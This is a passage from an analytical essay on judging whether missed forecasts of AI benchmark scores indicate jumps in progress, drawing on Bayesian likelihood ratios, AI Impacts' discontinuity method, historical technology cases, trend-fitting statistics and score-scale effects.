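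$$P(J \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid J)\,P(J)}{P(S \mid J)\,P(J) + P(S \mid \text{no } J)\,\bigl(1 - P(J)\bigr)}$$

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a jump had a 5% chance before the result came in, and that a jump would surprise forecasters 90% of the time. If these forecasters underestimate progress so often that they are also surprised 50% of the time when there is no jump, their surprise raises the probability of a jump from 5% to only about 9%. This is because the surprise is only 1.8 times as probable with a jump as without one (a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.5).

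Now suppose the forecasters know the trend and set sensible ranges around it, so that without a jump they are surprised only one time in 20. The likelihood ratio is then 18, and the same surprise raises the probability of a jump to about 49%, although the result and the jump are the same in both cases.

| Chance of surprise without a jump | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a jump after a surprise |
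|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 6% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 9% |
| 25% | 3.6 | 16% |
| 5% | 18 | 49% |
| 1% | 90 | 83% |

A reader could object that 5% is too low a starting point. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that abrupt gains should be common over the next decade, and gives the example of mathematics scores rising when language models began to use more computation while answering. Readers who agree might start from 30%. If the forecasters who are surprised half the time anyway were then surprised, these readers would move to 44%, 30 points of which they already held before the surprise. The objection is a good reason to start from a higher number, but it doesn't make those forecasters' surprise any more informative.

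The 0.9 is also generous, because it assumes that nearly every jump puts the outcome outside the forecasters' range. A year-end forecast can still be right despite a mid-year jump if progress before or after the jump is slow. With 0.6 instead, and forecasters who miss half the time even without a jump, a miss raises the probability of a jump only from 5% to 6%.

### Ways to miss a smooth curve

Forecasters can be surprised even when the measure they are predicting stays on its trend. How often this happens depends on how they make their forecasts, and the record contains several sources of error that would cause it.

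Some forecasters don't use the trend at all, as happened with Cybench, a hacking benchmark on which the AI Digest respondents predicted 62% and the result was 82%. Others start from an old number. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) acknowledge in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that they gave respondents 35% as the best existing score on Cybench, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

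Forecasters who extrapolate from past trends may do so in different ways. In the same survey, respondents who gave mid-range forecasts for RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, tended to refer to earlier rates of improvement. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that it often wasn't clear what data respondents had used, and that different extrapolations led to different forecasts. Some of the highest forecasts exceeded 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven problems.

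A new benchmark may have hardly any trend to extrapolate. When Hypermind's forecasters first predicted scores on MATH in 2021, almost the only results came from GPT-2 and GPT-3. A line through two weak early systems is a very poor basis for a prediction, so a sensible forecast would have covered a very wide range. Large early gains also had a precedent in LAMBADA, an older test of predicting the last word of a passage, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's publication.

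When a forecaster's range is too narrow, an ordinary error can look like a shock. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) compares several groups' forecasts. For the 2024 score on MATH, his median was 80.7% and his 95th percentile was 97.5%, while the Persuasion Tournament's AI experts had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. Metaculus's forecasters, who had another year of information, gave about a 15% chance that the score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile and a 7% chance that it would exceed his. For the superforecasters' 95th percentiles, the chances were 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. If a result above a forecaster's 95th percentile has a one-in-four chance even when the trend holds, rather than the stated one in 20, the table above gives a 16% probability of a jump instead of 49%.

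Hypermind's software also influenced the forecasts by capping their width. It displayed the current score too, and one participant suspected that this led less informed forecasters to predict lower scores. GPT-4's MMLU score fell far outside Hypermind's range, but this participant had known it for months before the public did and had skipped the question for that reason.

Forecasters can also misjudge spending even when they are right about the technology. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the Persuasion Tournament's forecasts of spending on the largest training runs with the assumptions in an Epoch AI model.

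| Source | Expected yearly growth in spending | Implied growth over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6.4% to 11% | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Experts | 5.7% to 19.5% | 1.2 to 1.7 times |
| Epoch AI's model | 34% to 91.4% | 2.4 to 7 times |

Epoch AI's figures are also estimates, so this compares two forecasts rather than a forecast with an outcome. It still shows how large an error can build up from this one input. A forecaster who knew exactly how test scores depend on computing power, but expected spending to grow 10% a year when it was growing 60%, would be surprised by every new model. Yet if spending had already been growing at 60% for years, the scores could have been following their old trend the whole time.

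A forecaster may also misjudge what a test requires. Much of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, turned out to be doable without the graphical interface, though pessimists had often argued that it needed visual skills that language models lacked. Erdil cites a 2016 magazine table of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Anyone who had predicted 2025 by imagining better versions of the systems in that table would have been astonished, whether progress in between was smooth or sudden.

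In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt also notes that companies may use training tricks they never publish. However careful they are, outsiders can allow for such improvements only by leaving room in their forecasts for causes they can't identify.

### One release can cause many misses

Several missed forecasts are much stronger evidence of a jump than one only if the misses are largely independent. Four independent misses, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.8, would have a combined ratio of $1.8^4 \approx 10.5$, which would raise a 5% probability of a jump to about 36%. But if all four have the same cause, such as forecasters underestimating language models in general, the last three add almost no evidence, and the probability rises only to about 9%.

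The benchmark record is closer to the second case. Steinhardt's review shows that both of the scores that resolved his questions in June 2023 came from versions of GPT-4. The MMLU score came from GPT-4 itself, with five worked examples in the prompt and no special training. The MATH score came from a version that OpenAI had trained further on mathematical solutions. Anyone who underestimated GPT-4 was therefore likely to forecast too low on both.

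Adding more forecasters doesn't solve this either, because they read the same papers and each other's work. One participant in the Persuasion Tournament, for example, cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again. If ten forecasters miss the same result for the same reason, their misses are closer to one observation than to ten.

### Forecasters against a simple extrapolation

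If forecasters were reliably more accurate than a simple extension of the past trend, a missed forecast would suggest that the trend extrapolation had missed too. But in the Persuasion Tournament, individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the Forecasting Research Institute found only weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

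This comparison pools all 38 resolved questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to carbon capture, and the Institute's summary gives no separate result for AI. The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and those advantages don't carry over to AI benchmarks. A forecast of no change on MATH would have been badly wrong, and the Mathematical Olympiad question had no series of scores to extrapolate. So we can't tell from the tournament whether extrapolation would have beaten its participants on AI. But it does show that forecasters with good records, even when their forecasts are combined, may be no more accurate than an extrapolation of the trend.

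There are older reasons to take straight-line extrapolation seriously. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the write-up of Katja Grace's first survey of machine-learning researchers, cites a long-term study in which political experts predicted worse than crude statistical extrapolations. It also notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been strikingly regular over long periods, although individual research breakthroughs are unpredictable. Erdil accepts extrapolation for tasks that AI can already do to some minimal standard. He thinks it fails for tasks on which current systems score close to zero, where a straight line can put success decades or centuries away.

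Repeated underestimates are still useful evidence about the forecasters who made them, and a reason to raise that group's next forecast of the same kind. It is less clear how far this lesson extends. In the Persuasion Tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risks such as human extinction, so knowing who was surprised by a benchmark result didn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

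### One curve, opposite surprises

Forecasters of the same curve often miss in different directions, whereas they should tend to miss in the same direction if surprise reflected the curve's shape. The best eligible score on MATH in June 2023 was 69.6%. Hypermind's forecasters had predicted 21% for that date when the contest began in 2021. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a later forecast for the same date, made after Minerva had reached 50.3%. Its median was 76.3%, and its middle half ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. The actual score was about 49 points above the first forecast and 7 points below the median of the second.

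The later forecasters disagreed with the earlier ones because they had more information, but that doesn't justify inferring a jump from a surprising result. Anyone who infers a jump from the Hypermind error should, by the same reasoning, infer a slowdown from the Metaculus error, and both inferences would rest on one number on one curve.

Forecasts for FrontierMath were split even more widely. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, far above the predictions AI Digest's respondents made before OpenAI announced o3 and somewhat below those made afterwards. Binksmith and colleagues point out that o3's reported 24% passed the earlier group's median a year early. The final score was well below what a group of 15 forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) expected at one point, when their median was 65.7% and they gave only a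 one-in-four chance of a score below 52%.

FrontierMath also shows that a yearly comparison can reveal little about what happened during the year. The survey's summary gives a starting score of 2%, a median forecast of 40% and a result of 40.7%, so the forecast was nearly exact, but the score rose unevenly. The record went from 2% to 24% with a single announcement. By October 2025 the best score on a single run was still only 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), and it then rose by about 12 points in the last two and a half months of the year.

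This is an imperfect example of a correct forecast despite a jump in progress, since the close match was partly luck and the 24% was OpenAI's own figure. But the general point doesn't depend on these details, because a year-end forecast concerns only one point on the curve. A steady climb and a leap followed by months of little change can both pass through that point.

The o3 result also misled people who took it as a guide to the new pace. Epoch AI's reviewer wrote in May 2025 that FrontierMath would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and later thought that overreacting to o3 had been one of his mistakes. If a forecaster treats a jump as a new slope and the old rate resumes, her next forecast will be too high instead of too low, even though the curve hasn't broken a second time.

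### When surprise is evidence

A missed forecast deserves more weight as evidence of a jump when the forecasters showed that they started from the trend, their ranges had contained results about as often as they claimed, and a simple extrapolation also missed. Without the first two conditions, misses are common even when nothing unusual happens. The third directly checks for a departure from the trend, because if the extrapolation was right, no jump is needed to explain the surprise.

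A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, comes close to meeting these conditions. She had finished third of 421 in the AI Digest survey, a good record, though from one contest. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she explains how she predicted METR's 50% time horizon for the end of 2026. In January the longest horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. Her median was higher, at 24 hours, because recent doublings might have been faster, and she gave a 60% chance to a horizon between roughly 15 and 40 hours.

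Within weeks, Cotra thought this was much too low. METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Starting from five hours, a horizon that doubles every seven months would reach 6.4 hours over that interval, and one that doubles every four months would reach 7.7. METR's estimate was above both, and exceeded the faster extrapolation by roughly two-thirds of a doubling. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

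Cotra's surprise is much better evidence about the curve than Hypermind's, because anyone can see the trend she used and check the new value against it. But it isn't strong evidence of a jump. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which included both extrapolated values. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already reported that its suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do, which makes high values hard to measure. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally either. She put more weight on how many of the software tasks longer than eight hours Opus 4.6 had solved at least once, which was 14 of 19.

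When a benchmark has a good series of past scores, comparing a new result with the extrapolated trend makes the forecasters' surprise partly redundant. Their surprise can still be informative, because they may know about planned spending, new training methods or unpublished results that the past scores don't reflect. If people with that knowledge and a record of calibrated forecasts also missed the gain, it was probably hard to predict from its causes as well as from the trend. On a new benchmark with only two or three low scores, the forecasters' ranges may be the only baseline. A result far above those ranges would be a real surprise, but with so little history nobody could tell whether the curve had jumped or had been that steep all along.

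## Measuring a departure from trend

When a measure has a usable series of past values, anyone can calculate how far a new result departs from the trend without knowing what forecasters expected. The research group AI Impacts developed a simple method for this. The group spent several years looking for sudden jumps in the history of technology, hoping to learn how likely one is in AI.

### Converting a jump into years

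AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump by how many years early it arrived. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new machine now reaches 800. That gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the machine is 95 years ahead of trend.

Write $y_0$ for the last record, $y$ for the new one, $r$ for the earlier yearly rate and $\Delta t$ for the years between the two records. With $\tau$ as the trend extrapolation, the number of years ahead is

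$$D = \frac{y-y_0}{r}-\Delta t = \frac{y-\tau}{r}$$

So $D$ is the departure from trend, $y-\tau$, converted into years. In the example, the machine was 190 units above the 610 that the trend implied, and 190 divided by 2 units per year is 95 years. Using years allows comparisons between jumps in quantities that have no common unit, such as the weight of ships and the speed of messages.

If the quantity grows by doubling every $T$ years, the same reasoning gives

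$$D = T\log_2\frac{y}{y_0}-\Delta t$$

Subtracting the elapsed time prevents the common mistake of treating any large jump as a departure from trend. If a record stands for a century and one machine then beats it by exactly a century's worth of progress, $D$ is zero, however large the step looks on a graph.

### Choosing the earlier trend

Before doing the division, the researcher has to choose a measure and decide what its earlier rate was. A new cotton gin, for instance, might change how much cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it or the number of injuries, but it might not cause a jump in all three. AI Impacts avoided measures that nobody cares about (one of its examples is the number of live fish in Times Square) and measures that somebody could construct specifically to contain a jump.

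A point needs at least two earlier points before it can count as a jump, because one earlier point is not enough to calculate a rate of progress. AI Impacts assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it is very clearly something else, and leans towards exponential when in doubt. If the record in the example had been 590 units ten years ago and 600 five years ago, the new machine would be 95 years ahead of a linear trend of two units a year, but 81 years ahead of an exponential trend of about 0.34% a year.

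The rate is an average between the first and last points of the period the researcher thinks is relevant. If a trend was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then became steep, AI Impacts might judge a record from 1992 only against progress since 1967.

Just after a jump, it is harder to decide whether to compare the next gain with the old rate or the new one. AI Impacts generally waits for two unusually large gains in a row and then starts a new trend at the third point. Suppose the invented index from the first section, which stood at 50 at the end of 2024, gains 35 points in each later year.

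| End of year | Index | Earlier rate used | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 85 | 10 a year (average since 2021) | 2.5 |
| 2026 | 120 | 16.25 a year (average since 2021) | 1.2 |
| 2027 | 155 | 35 a year (average since 2024) | 0 |

The index gains the same amount each year, but the measured jump shrinks to zero. At the end of 2025, the natural description is a one-off jump. The 2026 gain still registers as a second, smaller jump because AI Impacts hasn't yet abandoned the old trend. By 2027 it has, and the two apparent jumps look like the start of a change in slope. Waiting guards against mistaking one lucky result for a new pace, but it delays recognising a real one.

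AI Impacts calls a jump "robust" only if a researcher judges that it clearly departed from an established trend. When earlier data are sparse or uneven, a new point can be decades ahead of a trend line that there was little reason to trust. Grace (2020) applies this test to the Egyptian pyramids in *Discontinuous progress in history*. She counts the Pyramid of Djoser as a robust jump because, at 62.5 metres, it was nearly five times as tall as any known earlier structure. The next, the Meidum Pyramid, was also more than a thousand years ahead by the formula, but she doesn't count it as robust because the trend was unclear after Djoser.

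### The jumps AI Impacts found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) covers 38 trends, although Grace's post from the same month begins by counting 37. Ten events produced a "large" robust jump, equal to at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate: the Pyramid of Djoser, an outsized steamship, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, a German long-range gun, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor.

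Another 53 events produced smaller or less clear jumps. Five of these were clearly 10 to 100 years ahead of their trends. The other 48 were at least 10 years ahead, and often more than 100, but the earlier trends were too unclear for the result to mean much. Many famous inventions, including penicillin, produced no clear jump on the measures AI Impacts tried.

Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show how the method works. The measure is the highest temperature at which any material does this. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the record rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic raised it to 93. That gain of 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years at the old rate but took one, a jump of 140 years. Progress was also faster afterwards,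 at 5.7 kelvin a year, so the series contains both a jump and a slope change.

The case also shows that a discovery can be surprising without clearly departing from trend. Physicists had understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. A material found in 1986 contradicted them and won its discoverers a Nobel Prize, but it was only 26 years ahead of an uneven trend. Grace considers it surprising mainly for theoretical reasons. A similar material clearly broke the trend a year later, when physicists already knew that the supposed limit was wrong.

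Nuclear weapons produced a far larger jump. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures an explosive's power by how much TNT would do the same work as a given weight of it. Between about the year 800 and 1942, the best explosive went from half as powerful as TNT to slightly less than twice as powerful, nearly two doublings in 1,100 years. The bomb of 1945 was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which is some 11 further doublings, or about 7,000 years of progress at the old pace. AI Impacts also tried other ways of drawing the earlier trend, and all of them gave jumps of more than 3,000 years.

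The pace of progress in explosives also changed. Grace (2015) reports in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1960 the best explosive was 5 million times as powerful as TNT, which works out to one doubling every 18 months since 1945.

Rough cost figures for the same weapons show no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost roughly $10,400, not counting the rest of a conventional bomb. The same explosive power from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with the whole Manhattan Project included. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* also finds that manufacturing costs were comparable during the war. But it estimates that by 1950, with more than 100 weapons in the stockpile, nuclear bombing was about ten times cheaper than firebombing for the same number of deaths, even with the project's cost included.

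A jump can also be predictable. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aeroplane crossing before 1957 averaged under 300 knots. The first intercontinental missile therefore had to beat the aeroplane record by a wide margin, which AI Impacts puts at about 500 years. Grace points out that someone who had watched rocket speeds rise could plausibly have forecast this.

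Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one of the changes coincided with a jump. Grace presents this as a quick observation that needs checking before anyone relies on it. If the pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, and a forecaster who assumes the old rate will resume may again predict too little progress.

### The argument over a base rate

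Knowing how often technologies jump would give a starting probability for a jump in AI. AI Impacts reports several frequencies for large robust jumps.

| What is counted | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Trends with at least one large robust jump | 32% |
| New data points that were large robust jumps, on average | 1.4% |
| Large robust jumps per trend per year, on average | 0.001 |
| Share of a trend's total progress that came from such jumps, on average | 14% |

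The 1.4% is the most relevant of these for judging one new record, while the 32% concerns a trend's whole recorded history. People who disagree about whether jumps are "rare" may be using different rows.

AI Impacts started from around 90 suggestions of technologies that might have progressed suddenly, some of which it found by searching for images of abrupt graphs. A sample collected this way will contain more jumps than technology in general, so none of the figures is a plain base rate, and AI Impacts treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound. It also studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

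Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this selection. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps, read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the list. He guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, which gave him 4 in 50, or 8%. His measurements were looser because he relied on his own judgement instead of a formula, and he suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps.

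One of AI Impacts' researchers replied that Sempere had estimated how many technologies look like strong candidates for a jump, while the 32% was the share of strong candidates that proved to contain a large, robust jump. Eight technologies were on both lists. Sempere had classed seven of them as plausibly having big jumps, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those seven. Applying that fraction to Sempere's 24% gives about 10%, close to his own estimate, but eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion. The researcher also thought the true rate for a single technology was lower, because some of Sempere's categories were as broad as robotics, and a broad category is likely to contain a jump somewhere. Sempere checked this against his data and found big jumps in 24% of both the broad and the narrow categories.

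A commenter in the same discussion raised a more basic objection, that the exercise is almost useless for thinking about AI risk. The commenter argued that a historian who searches the archives long enough can find some number that rose smoothly before almost any upheaval, and that it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for the people who had to respond, as the arrival of large European ships was for the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he hadn't searched in that way. He had counted radar as a jump, for example, even though it went through many slightly better versions during the Second World War, because the whole process was so fast. That reply defends his count, but it also shows that his "discontinuity" covers some rapid progress that AI Impacts' formula might treat as a change in slope.

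Estimates of the base rate have mostly risen. AI Impacts called it "extremely low" when it had verified about five jumps of more than ten years. After finishing the larger set of cases, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had previously thought, though still not very common. A later reply to *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism* cited Sempere's sample as evidence that the 5% people kept mentioning in that conversation was much too low. For AI, Sempere suggested a 30% chance of a large robust jump at some point, but said he had reached that number by feel.

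### Why ten years is the wrong bar for AI

AI Impacts reports only jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate. On many AI measures, a jump of that size is impossible. If a benchmark's best score is $y_0$ percent and has been rising by $r$ points a year, even a perfect score the next day would be only $(100-y_0)/r$ years ahead of trend. If the best score rises from 10% to 90% in two years, it gains 40 points a year, so a jump from 10% straight to 100% would be 2.25 years ahead. From 50%, a ten-year jump is possible only if the score has been rising by 5 points a year or less.

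This weakens one of AI Impacts' results. AlexNet, the neural network whose win in a 2012 image-recognition contest did much to start the deep-learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of trend. But the contest's data began only in 2010, and such a short, fast-moving series could hardly have shown a ten-year jump. The group's other AI result is more informative because it covers chess program ratings from 1984 to 2018. The largest jump in those ratings, in 2007, was a bit over five years.

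Measures without a maximum score have a similar problem when scores grow quickly. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, a model ten years ahead of trend would need a horizon about 145,000 times the expected one. If the expected horizon were one hour, the model would have to complete tasks that take a skilled person about 70 working years.

A commenter on Sempere's post described a similar case for spending. He imagined a secret government project that had spent about a trillion dollars over five years, when ordinary AI projects cost around $100 million. The computing power used for AI training had been growing so fast that this project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of trend, too little to be included in AI Impacts' count. The commenter used this to argue that a large jump in investment was unlikely. The example also suggests that a threshold chosen for ships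 and bridges can miss extraordinary events.

Months ahead of trend are therefore a better unit for AI. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, more than doubled the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in two and a half months. If the trend is a doubling every seven months, that gain equals almost nine months of progress, so the model was a little over six months ahead. If the trend is a doubling every four months, the model was only about two and a half months ahead.

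One problem with lowering the threshold for a departure from trend is that measurement error becomes as large as the departure itself. Using the seven-month doubling time, Opus 4.6 would be two months behind trend at the bottom of METR's confidence interval and almost two years ahead at the top. Release dates also matter at this scale, since a company that holds back a finished model for three months shifts the result by three months.

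AI Impacts' 1.4% figure also can't be used for a jump of six months, because AI Impacts counted how often a technology was more than 10 or 100 years ahead of trend. Jumps that small may be routine in every technology. Someone who tracks 30 benchmarks with a six-month threshold will probably find one that exceeds it fairly often, by chance alone.

Comparing each jump with the earlier steps in the same series partly solves this problem. If the last ten records ranged from three months behind trend to four months ahead, a record five months ahead is unremarkable, and one 18 months ahead needs explaining. Grace notes that her group hadn't studied the distribution of step sizes, and suggests that knowing it would help estimate the chance of rare large steps. Ten records are still too few to tell a one-in-50 event from a one-in-500 event.

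### Testing lines against curves

Statisticians approach the problem by fitting several models to the whole series and comparing them. With $t$ for time and $s$ for the date of a suspected break, the main candidates are:

| Model | Formula |
|---|---|
| One straight line | $a+bt$ |
| Line with a jump | $a+bt$, plus $c$ from date $s$ onwards |
| Line with a change of slope | $a+bt$, plus $d\,(t-s)$ after date $s$ |
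| Smooth curve | $a+bt+ct^2$ |

In the jump model, $c/b$ is the number of years ahead of trend, so the model closely resembles AI Impacts' formula. The main difference is estimating the rate from every point instead of two. For quantities that grow by doubling, researchers usually fit the logarithm. Epoch AI has compared such models on its Capabilities Index.

A more flexible model almost always fits past data better, so a good fit is weak evidence for a model. Suppose the invented index's year-end values for 2021 to 2025 are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 70. Fitting each model by least squares gives the following results.

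| Model | Sum of squared errors to 2025 | Prediction for 2026 | Prediction for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 40 | 78 | 90 |
| Line with a jump in 2025 | 0 | 80 | 90 |
| Line with a new slope after 2024 | 0 | 90 | 110 |
| Smooth curve | 11.4 | 88 | 110 |

The jump and the new slope both fit the data perfectly, and the 2026 result will show which is right. Telling the new slope from the smooth curve will take much longer, because those two are equal in 2027 and only 5 points apart in 2028. By 2031, the curve is almost 37 points higher.

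One common correction charges a model for its flexibility. The Bayesian information criterion, for example, is

$$n\ln\frac{\text{SSE}}{n}+k\ln n$$

where SSE is the sum of squared errors, $n$ is the number of points and $k$ is the number of quantities the model estimates. Lower is better. Suppose a broken line halves the squared error of a single line. If both the new slope and the date of the break come from the data, the broken line wins by about 3.3 with 12 points and by only 0.6 with six, which is close to a tie. Many AI benchmarks have no more than six records before they become too easy.

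A stricter check is to test each model on data it wasn't fitted to. The analyst fits every model to the results up to some date, predicts the next result, and records the error, then adds that result to the data and repeats. A model that merely fits the noise will tend to predict badly.

The *Great Eastern*, a steamship on AI Impacts' list, was built in the 1850s and weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full series for ship sizes, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. Measured against an exponential trend, the *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead. But the warships' size had been growing more like a hyperbola, a curve that would have reached infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead, and the Navy series had no jumps left. The hyperbola fits the past with almost no jumps, but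 by Grace's account it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a ship that was larger on many measures. Testing the curve on later data would have ruled it out as a guide to the future.

Choosing the date of a break after seeing the data makes it easy to find a false one. Even when the underlying trend is steady, the data will have slow and fast stretches by chance, and an analyst who looks for the best place to bend the line will find the start of a fast one. Suppose she tries ten dates and accepts any break that would appear by chance only 5% of the time. If the ten tests were independent, she would find a false break in about 40% of steady series, since $1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

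An analyst who has searched a series for its best break can correct for that search by simulation. She generates thousands of artificial series from a single line with realistic noise, finds the best break in each, and counts how often it improves the fit at least as much as the break in the real data did. This works only if the noise is realistic, which is difficult to achieve for frontier scores. Their errors aren't independent, because each record is the highest score so far and several in a row may come from one company's methods.

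Picking the date from an outside event, such as the release of the first models trained to reason at length, is less safe than it seems if the analyst remembered that event because scores rose after it. AI Impacts' third-point rule has the same weakness, since researchers decide by eye, with the whole series in front of them, where a new period of growth began. The cleanest test is to write down what the slopes before and after the proposed date each imply for next year's records, then compare those predictions with the results.

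## How scores and test conditions create or hide jumps

AI Impacts' formula and the fitted lines both count a ten-point gain as the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, which is usually wrong for percentage scores. Steady improvement can look like a jump in the middle of a percentage scale, and a real jump can be hidden near the top. Changing how people run a test, or which questions it contains, can also create or hide a jump.

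### Equal gains, unequal percentages

Most tests have some easy questions, some very hard ones and many in between. A steadily improving system therefore gains marks slowly at first, quickly through the middle and slowly again near the top. Log-odds allow for this by comparing successes with failures. For a success rate $p$,

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and each increase of 1 in log-odds multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.7. In the next table, the log-odds of an imaginary family of models rise by 1.3 every year.

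| Year | Log-odds | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.9 | 2% | |
| 2 | −2.6 | 7% | 5 |
| 3 | −1.3 | 21% | 14 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 29 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 79% | 29 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 93% | 14 |

Someone who saw only the percentages would probably report a breakthrough around year 4 and a slowdown in year 6. AI Impacts' formula puts the third and fourth scores each almost two years ahead of trend when applied to the percentages, but zero years ahead when applied to the log-odds.

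Log-odds can also distort progress. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing scores about 25%, so a rise from 26% to 35% adds only 0.4 in log-odds, even though the model has gone from almost pure guessing to some real ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) corrects for this in one of its indices by subtracting the guessing rate from the score and dividing by the distance between the guessing rate and the highest attainable score. The corrected scores are about 1% and 13%, and the gain in log-odds becomes 2.4. Log-odds also magnify noise near 0% and 100%. On a test with 100 questions, going from 98 right to 99 adds 0.7, as much as going from 50 right to 67.

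The steepness of the middle of the curve depends on the questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that when a test's questions are all about equally hard, scores change a lot with ability near that level and barely change elsewhere. If a benchmark's author picks problems that no current system can solve, scores may stay near zero through several generations of models and then rise most of the way to 100% within one or two.

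### The MATH scores as a curve

A real series shows how much this correction can explain. These are the best eligible scores on MATH from the Hypermind contest.

| Date | Score | Log-odds | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | 6.9% | −2.60 | | |
| June 2022 | 50.3% | 0.01 | 43.4 | 2.61 |
| June 2023 | 69.6% | 0.83 | 19.3 | 0.82 |

The first gain was 2.2 times the second in percentage points and 3.2 times the second in log-odds, so the shape of the percentage scale doesn't explain why Minerva's result stands out. If anything, percentages understate the contrast.

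But the table can't show that Minerva broke a trend, because it contains only one score from before Minerva. At the following year's rate of 0.82 a year, a gain of 2.61 would take a little over three years, which would make Minerva more than two years early. That assumes the following year was normal. According to Steinhardt's review, the extra mathematical training behind the 69.6% used only 1.5 billion tokens (word fragments), against 26 billion for Minerva. More such training might have produced a higher score, so 2023 may look slow only because nobody tried it.

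The comparison also depends on the rule against calculators. GPT-4 reached 84.3% (log-odds of 1.68) with a tool for running code. If that score counted, the second gain would be 1.67 over about 13 months, and the first gain would be only 1.6 times as large.

### When every step has to be right

Scoring rules can make a curve even steeper. Many tests give credit only when the whole answer is right. If a task has $L$ steps and a system gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing the task is $p^L$.

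| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all 20 steps right | Number of steps it completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 12% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 36% | 13.5 |
| 97.5% | 60% | 27.4 |
| 99% | 82% | 69 |

A small improvement on each step, from 95% to 99%, raises success on the 20-step task by 46 points. The last column shows the task length $L$ at which success is 50%, found by solving $p^L = 1/2$. Progress looks more regular on this measure because halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. This may be one reason why a measure like METR's time horizon can stay near its trend while scores on individual benchmarks rise sharply.

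The formula is only a rough guide. A system that misreads a task will get many steps wrong together, and a system that checks its work can fix mistakes. Both effects raise the success rate above $p^L$ for the same average per-step accuracy.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

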